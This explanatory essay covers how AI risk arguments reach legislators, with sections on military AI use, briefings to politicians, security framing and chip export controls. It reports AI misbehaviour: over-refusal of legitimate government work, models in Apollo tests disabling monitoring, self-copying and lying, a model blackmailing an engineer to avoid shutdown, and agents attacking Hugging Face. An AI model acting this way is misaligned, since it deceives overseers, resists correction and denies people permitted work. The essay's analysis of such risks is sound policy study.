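OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Tom's Hardware reported that the deal would put OpenAI's models on the military's classified network. On 5 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

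A limit in one company's contract does little if the customer can buy a similar product elsewhere. Anthropic also could not have checked whether the Pentagon was respecting its limits, because it could not see how the military used Claude. A statute could bind the Pentagon regardless of supplier, and Congress could require reports on compliance.

In April, White House officials still discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the model the company had withheld because of its hacking ability. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from around that time indicating that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

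### Models that refuse orders

In April 2026, Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, raised the opposite worry, that a model might refuse a lawful order to kill. Models do sometimes refuse legitimate government work. In 2025, Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. Still, the kind of delay that is only an annoyance at a health agency could get a soldier killed in combat.

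Even a fairly accurate model would refuse more lawful orders than unlawful ones, because unlawful orders should be rare. Suppose a model receives 10,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful. If it refuses 90 per cent of the unlawful orders and 1 per cent of the lawful ones, it will refuse 9 unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones, so about 11 in 12 of its refusals will be mistakes.

A model that never refused would create a different danger. Soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly criminal orders, and the Moscow coup failed partly because officers refused to carry out their orders. People who fear that a small group could use machines to seize power therefore have a reason to want models that can refuse. But a model that overrides its operators on its own judgment is hard to correct, which gives people who fear a misaligned AI a reason to side with McGuire.

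One way to reduce both dangers is to let the model flag a doubtful order without giving it the final decision. It could send the order to a second officer, outside the chain of command of the officer who gave it, and act only if the second officer approved. Nuclear forces already require two people to act together before a launch. But a second approval takes time, so it would suit a planned strike much better than a ship's defence against an incoming missile.

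## How the arguments are put to legislators

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued in emails and court filings, with lawyers on both sides, but most legislators hear about the dangers of AI in a short meeting, a colleague's letter or a debate with strict time limits. Few know much about the subject beforehand. In Britain, a group called ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, has briefed politicians one by one. Its policy adviser García Martínez estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that 80 to 85 per cent of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff.

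### Expert authority

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

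García Martínez explains why campaigners rely on the list of signatories. If she tells a politician that AI could cause extinction, the politician asks how, and a stranger from a campaign group has little standing to answer. So she hands over the list first. Some politicians remark as they read it that even Bill Gates signed. She then explains what worries the signatories.

Some politicians reply that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google so he could speak freely, and that employees have given up valuable shares to issue warnings. This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but sincere experts can still be wrong. The statement leaves out how likely extinction is, how it would happen and what governments should do. Sam Altman signed it and still runs a company building AI. A list of signatories omits everyone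 who declined to sign, so the large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues is better evidence of what researchers think.

Some of ControlAI's talking points have since appeared in Parliament. García Martínez recommends the phrase that AI is "grown, not built" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how AI systems work. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026 about whether advanced AI would remain controllable, Lady Foster made the first point and Lord Goldsmith the second (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lady Cass dropped some of her quotations because the peers had already heard them.

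Nine of the twelve peers who spoke before the minister are on the list of supporters published with ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. Lord Fairfax, who opened the debate, thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech. This doesn't make the quotations less accurate, but much of the agreement among the speakers had a common source.

### Testimony from insiders

In early September 2026, Congress was paying little attention to AI safety, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Reuters had also just revealed that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May and used it as a message board. The Senate was in recess until 14 September, and *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported on 4 September that politicians were focused on other matters.

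Four days later, Jacob Coxon published the warning about extinction that caused the alarm in Washington. He had worked at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic, and he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. Current Anthropic employees backed him up. Solender quotes one of them, Evan Hubinger, as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another, Samuel Marks, wrote that this could happen within a few years. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress.

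The hacking incidents had not had this effect by themselves, but they had already made the warning more believable. The Senate was also about to return to work, so the few posts were probably not the only cause.

Insider testimony is persuasive mainly because insiders may give something up to offer it. An employee who resigns and gives up shares has less reason to exaggerate than an executive who is raising money, which makes it easier to believe that Coxon was sincere. But his best-known claim was about what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger and Marks could confirm that belief without showing that it was correct. Legislators still needed an argument for the belief, and at least one senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong.

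The immediate effect on legislation was small. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold. Republican leaders showed no urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the election. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027.

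### Demonstrations and incidents

Many politicians know AI only as a chatbot. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Examples of models behaving badly are meant to help politicians connect the chatbot they know with the warnings about AI.

García Martínez recommends a video of under two minutes about experiments by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The researchers gave models a goal, then let them discover that their developers intended to replace or restrict them. Some models tried to switch off the monitoring or copy themselves elsewhere, and some denied it when questioned.

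Speakers in Parliament have used similar examples. Lord Goldsmith told the Lords about an experiment in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had invented the company and the engineer, planted emails about an affair, and left the model few other ways to protect itself. The test showed that the model could choose blackmail, but gave little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. Speakers with only three minutes usually cut the details of the set-up first.

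Real incidents avoid this weakness. On 10 December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber for MPs. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), he described a spying operation in which a group backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 targets. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion work by itself. This is strong evidence of misuse, but it does little to show that AI will turn against its users, because the model was serving them. The Hugging Face attack is more relevant to loss of control, because nobody had designed the exercise to provoke it.

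Incidents seem to attract legislators' attention, judging by the title of IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But a legislator who hears about a hack may reasonably want a law about hacking. An advocate of banning superintelligence still has to argue that the same behaviour would become much more dangerous in a more capable system.

### Comparisons with drugs, bridges and aircraft

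Another common argument, which needs little technical knowledge, is that AI companies should have to demonstrate safety first, as companies in comparable high-risk industries must. García Martínez gives the examples of bridges, which must withstand several times their maximum expected load, new drugs, which must go through several phases of trials, and aircraft, which regulators must certify before they carry passengers. Mohamed told MPs that even a sandwich was more heavily regulated than an AI company. In the United States, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*).

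In a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to run, 87 per cent of British respondents supported requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

The comparison is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, but it leaves open what would count as proof. Engineers know roughly how much traffic a bridge will carry and can calculate when the steel will fail. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for a frontier model, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently afterwards. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, told the Westminster Hall debate that AI does not give the same answer twice, so the usual method of checking outputs against expected results is unreliable. If developers cannot prove safety, requiring them to do so amounts to a ban until someone finds a way. Some campaigners would welcome a ban, but legislators who thought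 they were voting for something like drug approval might not.

Different comparisons also suggest different kinds of law. Comparing AI to medicines suggests licensing the models themselves, because a medicines agency approves the drug itself. Wrigley preferred to compare AI to a wheel and argued that Parliament should regulate the car, which suggests limiting how AI is used.

Lady Harding offered the Lords a less familiar precedent, the 14-day limit on research on human embryos. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed it in the early 1980s, when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only a couple of days. The rule therefore forbade something that nobody could yet do, and it has lasted 40 years. This resembles a ban on superintelligence more closely than bridges or drugs do. But there is no sign that a model is close to superintelligence as simple as counting the days of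 an embryo's development.

### The language of national security

ControlAI's statement cites both extinction and security risks. Its signatories note that leading scientists and chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They welcome specialised AI for science and medicine but warn that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

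The statement's careful wording makes it easier to sign. It attributes the claim about extinction to experts, while the signatories' own warning is about security. Its request was already in Labour's manifesto. The statement does not mention a ban, although García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, says that later conversations focused on one. A signature is therefore good evidence that a politician is concerned and wants regulation, weaker evidence that they expect extinction, and no evidence that they support a ban.

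Other advocates quote security officials. Fairfax based his question to the Lords on a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The minister, Lord Leong, agreed that the warning was not about "science fiction scenarios". In a letter released by his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders asked the heads of three AI companies to pause development and quoted the head of the CIA as calling AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

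AI companies use similar language. They briefed several congressional committees on their hacking models in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson describing regular briefings on models' "national security implications".

### Extinction and weapons on the same agenda

Advocates often list military dangers beside loss of control, but they rarely give the two equal time.

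The most balanced treatment is the briefing booklet by the Federation of American Scientists, which preceded a longer report with the Future of Life Institute in May 2026. The booklet begins with existing dangers that AI could make worse, including cyberattacks, the spread of biological and nuclear weapons, and escalation between armed forces that use AI. It then turns to systems that people might be unable to control, a concern it attributes to "some analysts".

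The booklet applies three views of AI to cyberattacks. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype will consider the danger overrated. Someone who sees it as a normal technology will expect defences to spread over the next couple of decades. Someone who expects superintelligence may want a revolutionary change in regulation. The booklet recommends measures that make sense on all three views, such as better testing and incident reporting. This makes it useful to a divided committee, but it also means that the booklet avoids the hardest choices, proposing neither a ban on superintelligence nor a specific limit on autonomous weapons.

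Legislators could usefully ask anyone proposing a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether it would arrive while there is still time to act. An advocate of a weapons rule could point to test results or battlefield errors. Someone worried about an AI system that hides its intentions would have a harder time answering, because the decisive evidence might come too late.

Mohamed opened the Westminster Hall debate by defining AI safety as the possibility that AI could harm or kill people through autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, biological threats or escape from human control. He did not mention autonomous weapons again, and spent much of the speech on jobs, scams, mental health and energy use before turning to extinction. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, briefly raised the concern that armed forces were putting poorly understood technology into military hardware. Chi Onwurah, who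 chairs the Commons science committee, noted that the Defence Committee had already looked at AI in defence, which may be one reason MPs said little about it.

Nobody in the Lords raised autonomous weapons. Lady Kidron came closest when she mentioned the Ministry of Defence's new £240 million contract with Palantir for "critical operational decision-making support". Palantir is the American company behind the Maven targeting software, but she objected to Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers. Fairfax asked the government to acknowledge publicly that superintelligence could cause extinction, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. Leong accepted none of these requests and pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 frontier models, and to a fund of up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable.

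Sanders called a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026. His invitation promised a discussion of "this recent incident and the extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity", according to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026). The invitation cited Coxon's post and did not mention weapons.

The three speakers had different ways of persuading senators. Hinton brought scientific authority, and puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams. Tegmark was an experienced campaigner. Ajeya Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face attack and could describe what the agents did. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted that nobody from the leading AI companies was due to speak. Senators therefore had an hour with three people who were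 already worried, and no sceptic to question them. Tegmark said afterwards that concern about AI was finally getting through in Washington, but he was one of the speakers and so not an impartial judge.

### How well persuasion works

ControlAI reports that García Martínez held 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them with politicians in person and the rest with staff alone. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, peers 35 per cent and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 per cent. About one in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers signed the statement, which had more than 100 supporters by February 2026.

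Early on, parliamentary staff and some MPs told the group that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, though signatures came slowly at first. The pace picked up once the campaign had 40 or 50, because supporters introduced their colleagues and constituents wrote to their MPs.

At the original rate of one in three, 126 briefings would have produced about 42 signatures. Either later briefings were much more successful or many people signed for other reasons, such as seeing a trusted colleague's name. Both explanations fit García Martínez's account. But the later signatures are then weaker evidence of the argument's strength, since some politicians were partly following others.

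The politicians who met ControlAI had also chosen to do so. ControlAI reduced this problem by writing to many who had shown no interest in AI, but the one-in-three figure excludes those who ignored every message. There was no comparison group either. The supporters make up about 6 per cent of the members of the two Houses and the three devolved legislatures, and signing a statement is much easier for a politician than voting against their party.

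A field experiment on American state legislators avoids some of these problems. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with The Future Society, a policy organisation, to email 7,355 legislators about AI. They randomly assigned each legislator to receive a story, expert information or, in the control group, a more basic message. They then measured engagement, for instance by whether legislators clicked on links to further material.

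Stories and expert information both increased engagement compared with the control message, by about the same amount. The similarity is surprising for such a technical subject, and it suggests that an account like Coxon's could attract as much interest as a long report. Random assignment makes it much more likely that the messages caused the difference. But a click is evidence of curiosity rather than support, and the experiment did not compare warnings of extinction with warnings about weapons.

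*What Washington Says About AGI* is the best overview of how members of Congress view artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. For about $300, the study used one AI model to search for every member's public statements and another to score members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China drove their views.

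The search found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 took AGI seriously. They came from both parties, though those most concerned about existential risk were mostly Democrats.

China was a much more common theme. The study gives no percentage, but it reports that most members had relations with China in mind when they spoke about AI, and that the most conservative were more likely to care only about China. Of the 21 members it names as taking AGI seriously, five were concerned only about losing a race with China and two were mostly concerned about that. So at least a third of these members concluded that the United States should build very powerful AI first.

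The scores are noisy, as the author admits, and politicians' statements can differ from their beliefs and votes. The study also predates the warnings of September 2026. Still, its findings match Zvi Mowshowitz's account of a Senate hearing with Sam Altman in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Mowshowitz heard almost no mention of catastrophic risks and none of existential ones, while talk of a race dominated.

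### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. This is true only if the warnings take attention from those harms rather than from unrelated subjects, and lawmakers do less about the harms as a result.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the effect on the public in three experiments, published in *PNAS* in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits, then said how much various dangers worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate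 harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read.

That is strong evidence against a simple version of the critics' claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide up. It also fits the analysis by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, discussed above, which found the objection's first premises weak. But the experiments could not show what happens after years of coverage.

A result about the public's concern does not show how a committee will divide its time, because people can become more worried overall while the number of hearings stays limited. If a committee holds 20 hearings a year and devotes four to superintelligence, it has 16 left for everything else, however much its members care about fraud or discrimination. Whether the four hearings distract from those issues depends on what they replaced. They would take no time from AI fraud, for example, if the committee would otherwise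 have spent them on broadband.

The Westminster Hall debate gives some reassurance that talk of extinction need not crowd out present concerns. It opened with what Mohamed called "the potential end of the world", yet the next nine MPs to make speeches spent most of their time on present concerns, including biased algorithms, disinformation, voice-cloning scams and children's use of chatbots. One described an AI copy of himself that wrote dating profiles on request. MPs seem to have used the debate about extinction to discuss these other issues. But a single debate without a vote is weak evidence of how governments allocate money and staff.

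Different congressional committees handle AI weapons and extinction risk, so the two subjects compete mainly for floor time, which party leaders allocate. By September 2026, the House Speaker had chosen to give some of the few remaining floor days to a bill on data centres.

Britain has one reasonably clear case of displacement, but security concerns caused it. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Shockat Adam, an independent MP, complained in the Westminster Hall debate that the institute's remit had narrowed to cybercrime, biological misuse and national security, leaving out algorithmic bias, discrimination and freedom of expression. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that the change had muddled two distinct concepts.

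### For and against security wording

Advocates get a hearing when they describe AI risk as a security threat. Ministers have to answer a warning from the head of MI5, but they may feel free to leave a philosopher's warning to another department. Politicians of both parties can talk about security without seeming eccentric. Russell told MPs that nobody had to be a "catastrophist or conspiracy theorist" to worry about poorly understood technology in military equipment. The description is also accurate, though incomplete, because a system that escaped human control would endanger every country's security, whatever else it did.

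National security usually brings an enemy to mind, so a legislator who hears that AI resembles a nuclear weapon may decide that the country needs more AI, sooner. Sanders quoted the CIA's comparison to support a pause, but the first nuclear weapons led to a long arms race before they led to arms control. In September, after the leaders of the major AI companies had called for slower development and urgent legislation, President Trump alleged a conspiracy against AI that pleased only China and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). The study of Congress suggests that many members would hear a security argument the same way.

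Describing AI risk in security terms also favours export controls, secret testing and better network defences, all of which security agencies know how to run. It lends less support to publishing safety results openly or sharing them with China, even if both would reduce the risk that everyone loses control of AI.

Sanders has tried to avoid framing AI as a race with China by speaking of humanity instead. In April 2026 he brought American and Chinese researchers together at the Capitol and called for cooperation. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes this as a clear break with both parties' usual approach. He compared AI development to a "runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. The audience was largely congressional staff and progressive activists,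 according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, so the event provides little evidence about whether the message would persuade a Republican senator on the Armed Services Committee.

Speaking plainly about extinction may also carry less political risk than advocates once feared. Hashim and colleagues cite a September poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17 per cent called that outcome almost certain. Together with ControlAI's signatures, the poll weakens the case for replacing arguments about extinction with arguments about security, though not the case for using both.

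An advocate can make the security argument in both Beijing and London if it includes loss of control. "Superintelligence would compromise national security" is then equally true in both places, because winning a race does not protect a country from a system that nobody can control. García Martínez advises campaigners to give every party the same message, because politicians talk to one another. An advocate who tells one office that the danger is China, and the next that it is the technology itself, will soon have trouble getting meetings with either.

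## Why some policymakers find existential arguments harder to act on

The senior House Democrat who thought Jacob Coxon was wrong about extinction told Solender, on condition of anonymity, that anyone who brings in extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". Legislators hear many forecasts of disaster, often from people who want something, and cannot look into each one. Discounting extreme predictions saves time, but it would lead them to dismiss correct warnings of extinction along with false ones.

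Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a defence industry conference that the September warnings were little more than fear of data centres and of change, put into well-written tweets, according to The Korea Daily. He expected competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government to deal with the real risks. Many people do dislike data centres, but that is a poor explanation for why Coxon and the Anthropic employees who backed him spoke out, since they had chosen careers building AI.

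Some House Republicans suspected AI companies' motives. Troy Downing of Montana, who once founded an online calendar company, said that executives who fear the technology could stop it "in their own shops", and that "there's something else going on there". *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) also quotes Brad Knott of North Carolina, who distrusts big businesses that "leverage big government to suppress competition".

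Downing's puzzle has an innocent explanation. A company that stops alone leaves the work to its rivals, so an executive who was sincerely afraid would ask for a rule that binds everyone. But an executive who wanted to burden smaller competitors with paperwork would ask for the same thing, so legislators can infer little about motive from the request. They can address Knott's worry in the text of a bill, for example by exempting small developers.

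When asked whether Congress should act before the end of the year, Ralph Norman of South Carolina said, "It's too complex a subject." Jimmy Patronis of Florida also doubted that Congress had the expertise, though he wanted AI to have a kill switch. Congress is partly responsible for this lack of expertise because in 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its in-house advisers on new technology. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for rebuilding that capacity. Congress already regulates other complex subjects, such as medicines and reactors, by leaving the technical rules to agencies.

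President Trump called the idea that AI threatens humanity "a HOAX". Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the House task force on AI, interpreted the remark as an objection to excessive regulation rather than to all oversight.

A more careful case for delay concerns priorities. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepted that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous but advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms. That advice relied on a forecast that soon looked wrong. In July 2025, the commentary found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Anthropic estimates that 13 months later its model was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. Putting urgent harms first is still sensible if the larger danger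 is decades away.

A British parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian did not dispute the danger, and more evidence of it would not have answered the question. García Martínez contrasts superintelligence with a poor bus service that stops constituents from getting to work. An MP can write to the bus company, question the council and find out within months whether anything has changed.

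Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thinks the difficulty is exaggerated. He told Solender that cutting the federal debt would take decades and great political courage, but that regulating AI is "so straightforward", since even the industry wants it. The comparison is partly fair, because a rule for a few AI companies takes nothing directly from most voters, while cutting the debt means higher taxes or lower spending. But Landsman was talking about regulation in general, and those who agreed that there should be a law still disagreed about what it should contain. By December, Congress had three rival bills.

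### What officials worry about

Studies of officials suggest that most think first about dangers closer to their own work. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. For the period from 2025 to 2050, 83 per cent expected AI to increase surveillance and 69 per cent expected more misinformation. They were much less sure how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers, with 24 per cent answering "don't know".

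Support for government regulation rose from 56 to 74 per cent between the two surveys, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. ChatGPT was released between them, so a visible product may have changed more minds than years of argument. But 52 per cent of respondents felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any such decisions in the next few years. The survey is only a loose guide to opinion in Congress today, because the answers are more than three years old and county officials have no power over frontier models.

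Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed a European panel in two rounds in mid-2024. They invited 203 people and heard from 29, with only five policymakers in each round, too few to represent the European institutions. Several respondents said without being asked that near-term and medium-term risks to society concerned them more than long-term existential ones. In the first round, 18 per cent, or about four people, expected extreme risks within twenty years. The panel also tended to think the most desirable policies, such as a bigger role for citizens, were less likely to happen, which bears on the parliamentarian's question. If officials set aside policies that look unlikely, and this is also why those policies look unlikely, a good policy can fail without anyone opposing it.

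American states have left a written record. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of all 18 state committees on AI that had published one, and compared them with research literature that classifies AI's risks. They counted every mention of a risk, however brief:

| Risk | State reports | Research literature |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |
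| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Loss of human agency | 5% | 33% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |

The zero is striking because a single sentence in any of the 18 reports would have changed it. But the comparison favours the researchers, since Migineishvili and colleagues used literature written specifically to list risks, while many of the committees were told to study jobs, economic growth and the state's own use of AI. The reports date from 2020 to 2025, before the hacking incidents of 2026.

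The committees were also fairly vague about the risks they did discuss. Many of their recommendations only called for more study, more data or another committee, and some reports never defined AI. Vagueness is therefore not limited to warnings of extinction. States have written vaguely about bias too, even though it already affects people and courts have dealt with discrimination for decades.

### Eight tests of whether a concern is actionable

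Policymakers who call an argument "not actionable" may mean that the evidence is poor, that no agency has the power to act, or that the remedy is too expensive, and each objection calls for a different reply. The eight questions below separate such meanings. They were written for this comparison, and no legislature uses them as a formal standard.

1. Can anyone show the harm, or something close to it?
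2. Can a law define the thing it limits?
3. Are the people who must obey within reach of the law?
4. Does some authority already have an instrument it can use?
5. Can inspectors check compliance?
6. Is a committee clearly responsible?
7. Would results be visible within a term of office?
8. Is the cost bearable if rivals do not follow?

The ratings in the table assume a member of the US Congress who picks the most workable restriction for each danger. Other people could reasonably disagree with several of the ratings.

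| Test | Extinction through loss of control | AI-aided bioweapons | Autonomous weapons | AI in nuclear launch | Advanced chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm shown | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Object defined | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Actor within reach | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instrument at hand | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance checkable | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
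| Committee responsible | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results within a term | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost bearable alone | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Extinction is the only danger not rated "yes" on any criterion. Its rating for harm is "partly" because the Hugging Face attack showed agents working together against their operators' wishes. A sceptic would say that this rating should be "no" as well, since no AI system has tried to take power from humanity. The test is also somewhat unfair, because nobody would be left to examine the evidence after an extinction. For irreversible dangers, legislators can at most ask for evidence of the earlier steps.

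Superintelligence is hard to define in law because it does not exist yet, so a statute would have to ban it by describing what it could do. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wants to outlaw a nearer-term technology, AI that trains itself, according to Focal News' *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026). Self-training is easier to picture, but companies already use models to write training software and to grade other models' answers. A lawyer would need to know whether a company breaks the law when AI does half of this work, or nine tenths, or only when no employee approves the result. Congress could settle that with a rule, even a somewhat arbitrary one, such as requiring a named person to authorise every training run.

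Compliance gets a "no" because inspectors could confirm that a company had followed a procedure, but not that its model had safe goals. Someone who favours a complete ban might rate it "partly", since inspectors can at least find and watch large data centres. The cost depends on whether Congress chooses a pause or a milder measure, such as an off-switch.

Bioweapons get a "partly" for reach because the law can reach some of the people involved more easily than others. A law can require an American company to block dangerous questions, but it does little to restrain someone who has downloaded a foreign model and removed the safeguards. Legislators can also regulate companies that make DNA to order, which can check both the customer and the requested sequence, whichever model the customer consulted. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce has already taken up the danger. At its December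 2025 hearing on AI and biosecurity, the subcommittee's chairman, John Joyce, asked whether existing safeguards and reporting systems were still adequate, which is a question an agency can answer.

Autonomous weapons do well on most of the tests because Congress funds them and can attach conditions to the money. Some entries are doubtful because, in the hard cases described above, the same munition can be autonomous or not depending on its orders, and because of the fear that a rival will not wait for human approval.

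The column on AI in nuclear launch is the most instructive. Preventing an accidental nuclear war, like preventing extinction, produces no visible result, and Congress cannot inspect Chinese or Russian launch procedures. The Senate Armed Services Committee still approved a ban in its June draft. The ban covers a narrow use, Congress can regulate the armed forces directly, and a country loses little by keeping its own launch decision in human hands even if a rival does not. A poor rating on the fifth test, whether others' compliance can be checked, can therefore be offset by a good rating on the last, whether the limit is worth having alone.

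Adding up the "yes" entries would therefore be misleading. A single failure can also be enough to block a measure. The military powers blocked binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, even though these weapons do better in the table than bioweapons.

### Chip exports, where a specific concern became a rule

Frontier models run on specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Officials in Washington have long worried that Chinese companies and armed forces will use these chips to catch up. This concern became a binding rule in large part because of existing law.

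The Commerce Department did not need a new vote in Congress when it first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022. Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act already let the department require licences to export goods with both military and civilian uses, and refuse to grant them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules, and the Senate Banking Committee oversees the bureau, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2026).

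The object is also easy to define, because engineers can measure a chip. Rules issued in October 2023 used a figure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Under the US export rules of October 2023, a chip needed a licence for sale to China if its performance score reached 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A second test covered less powerful chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The H20, designed for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion and scores about 2,400. An exporter can calculate this score before shipping a chip, but a developer has no comparable way to calculate whether a planned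 model will be dangerous.

However, the control did not stop a Chinese laboratory from renting time on the chips in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. For example, a data centre in Malaysia that rents most of its chips to a laboratory in Beijing used to fall outside the control because of where the chips were, but now the customer's identity matters too. As an interim final rule, it took effect without waiting for the usual round of public comment and revision.

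The best indication of the rule's effect so far is a forecast attributed to Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to the overseas chips. However, licences, exemptions and evasion may leave it with some access. The rule was only weeks old in early December, so nobody could yet have measured its effect on a new model. Still, a member of Congress could check the time between releases before the next election.

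Evasion is the most obvious limit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Remote access may be harder to police than shipping, because a Chinese customer can rent chips through a company registered elsewhere or spread its work over several data centres so that none seems to supply much.

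Technical definitions go out of date here too. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version of the H100 with slower connections until the 2023 rule restricted that version too. Better training methods also make hardware limits less effective. If they cut the computing needed for a given result by two thirds each year, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips could match the rival's present result in about two years. The controls would then only delay the laboratory, and their value would depend on what the leading country did in the meantime.

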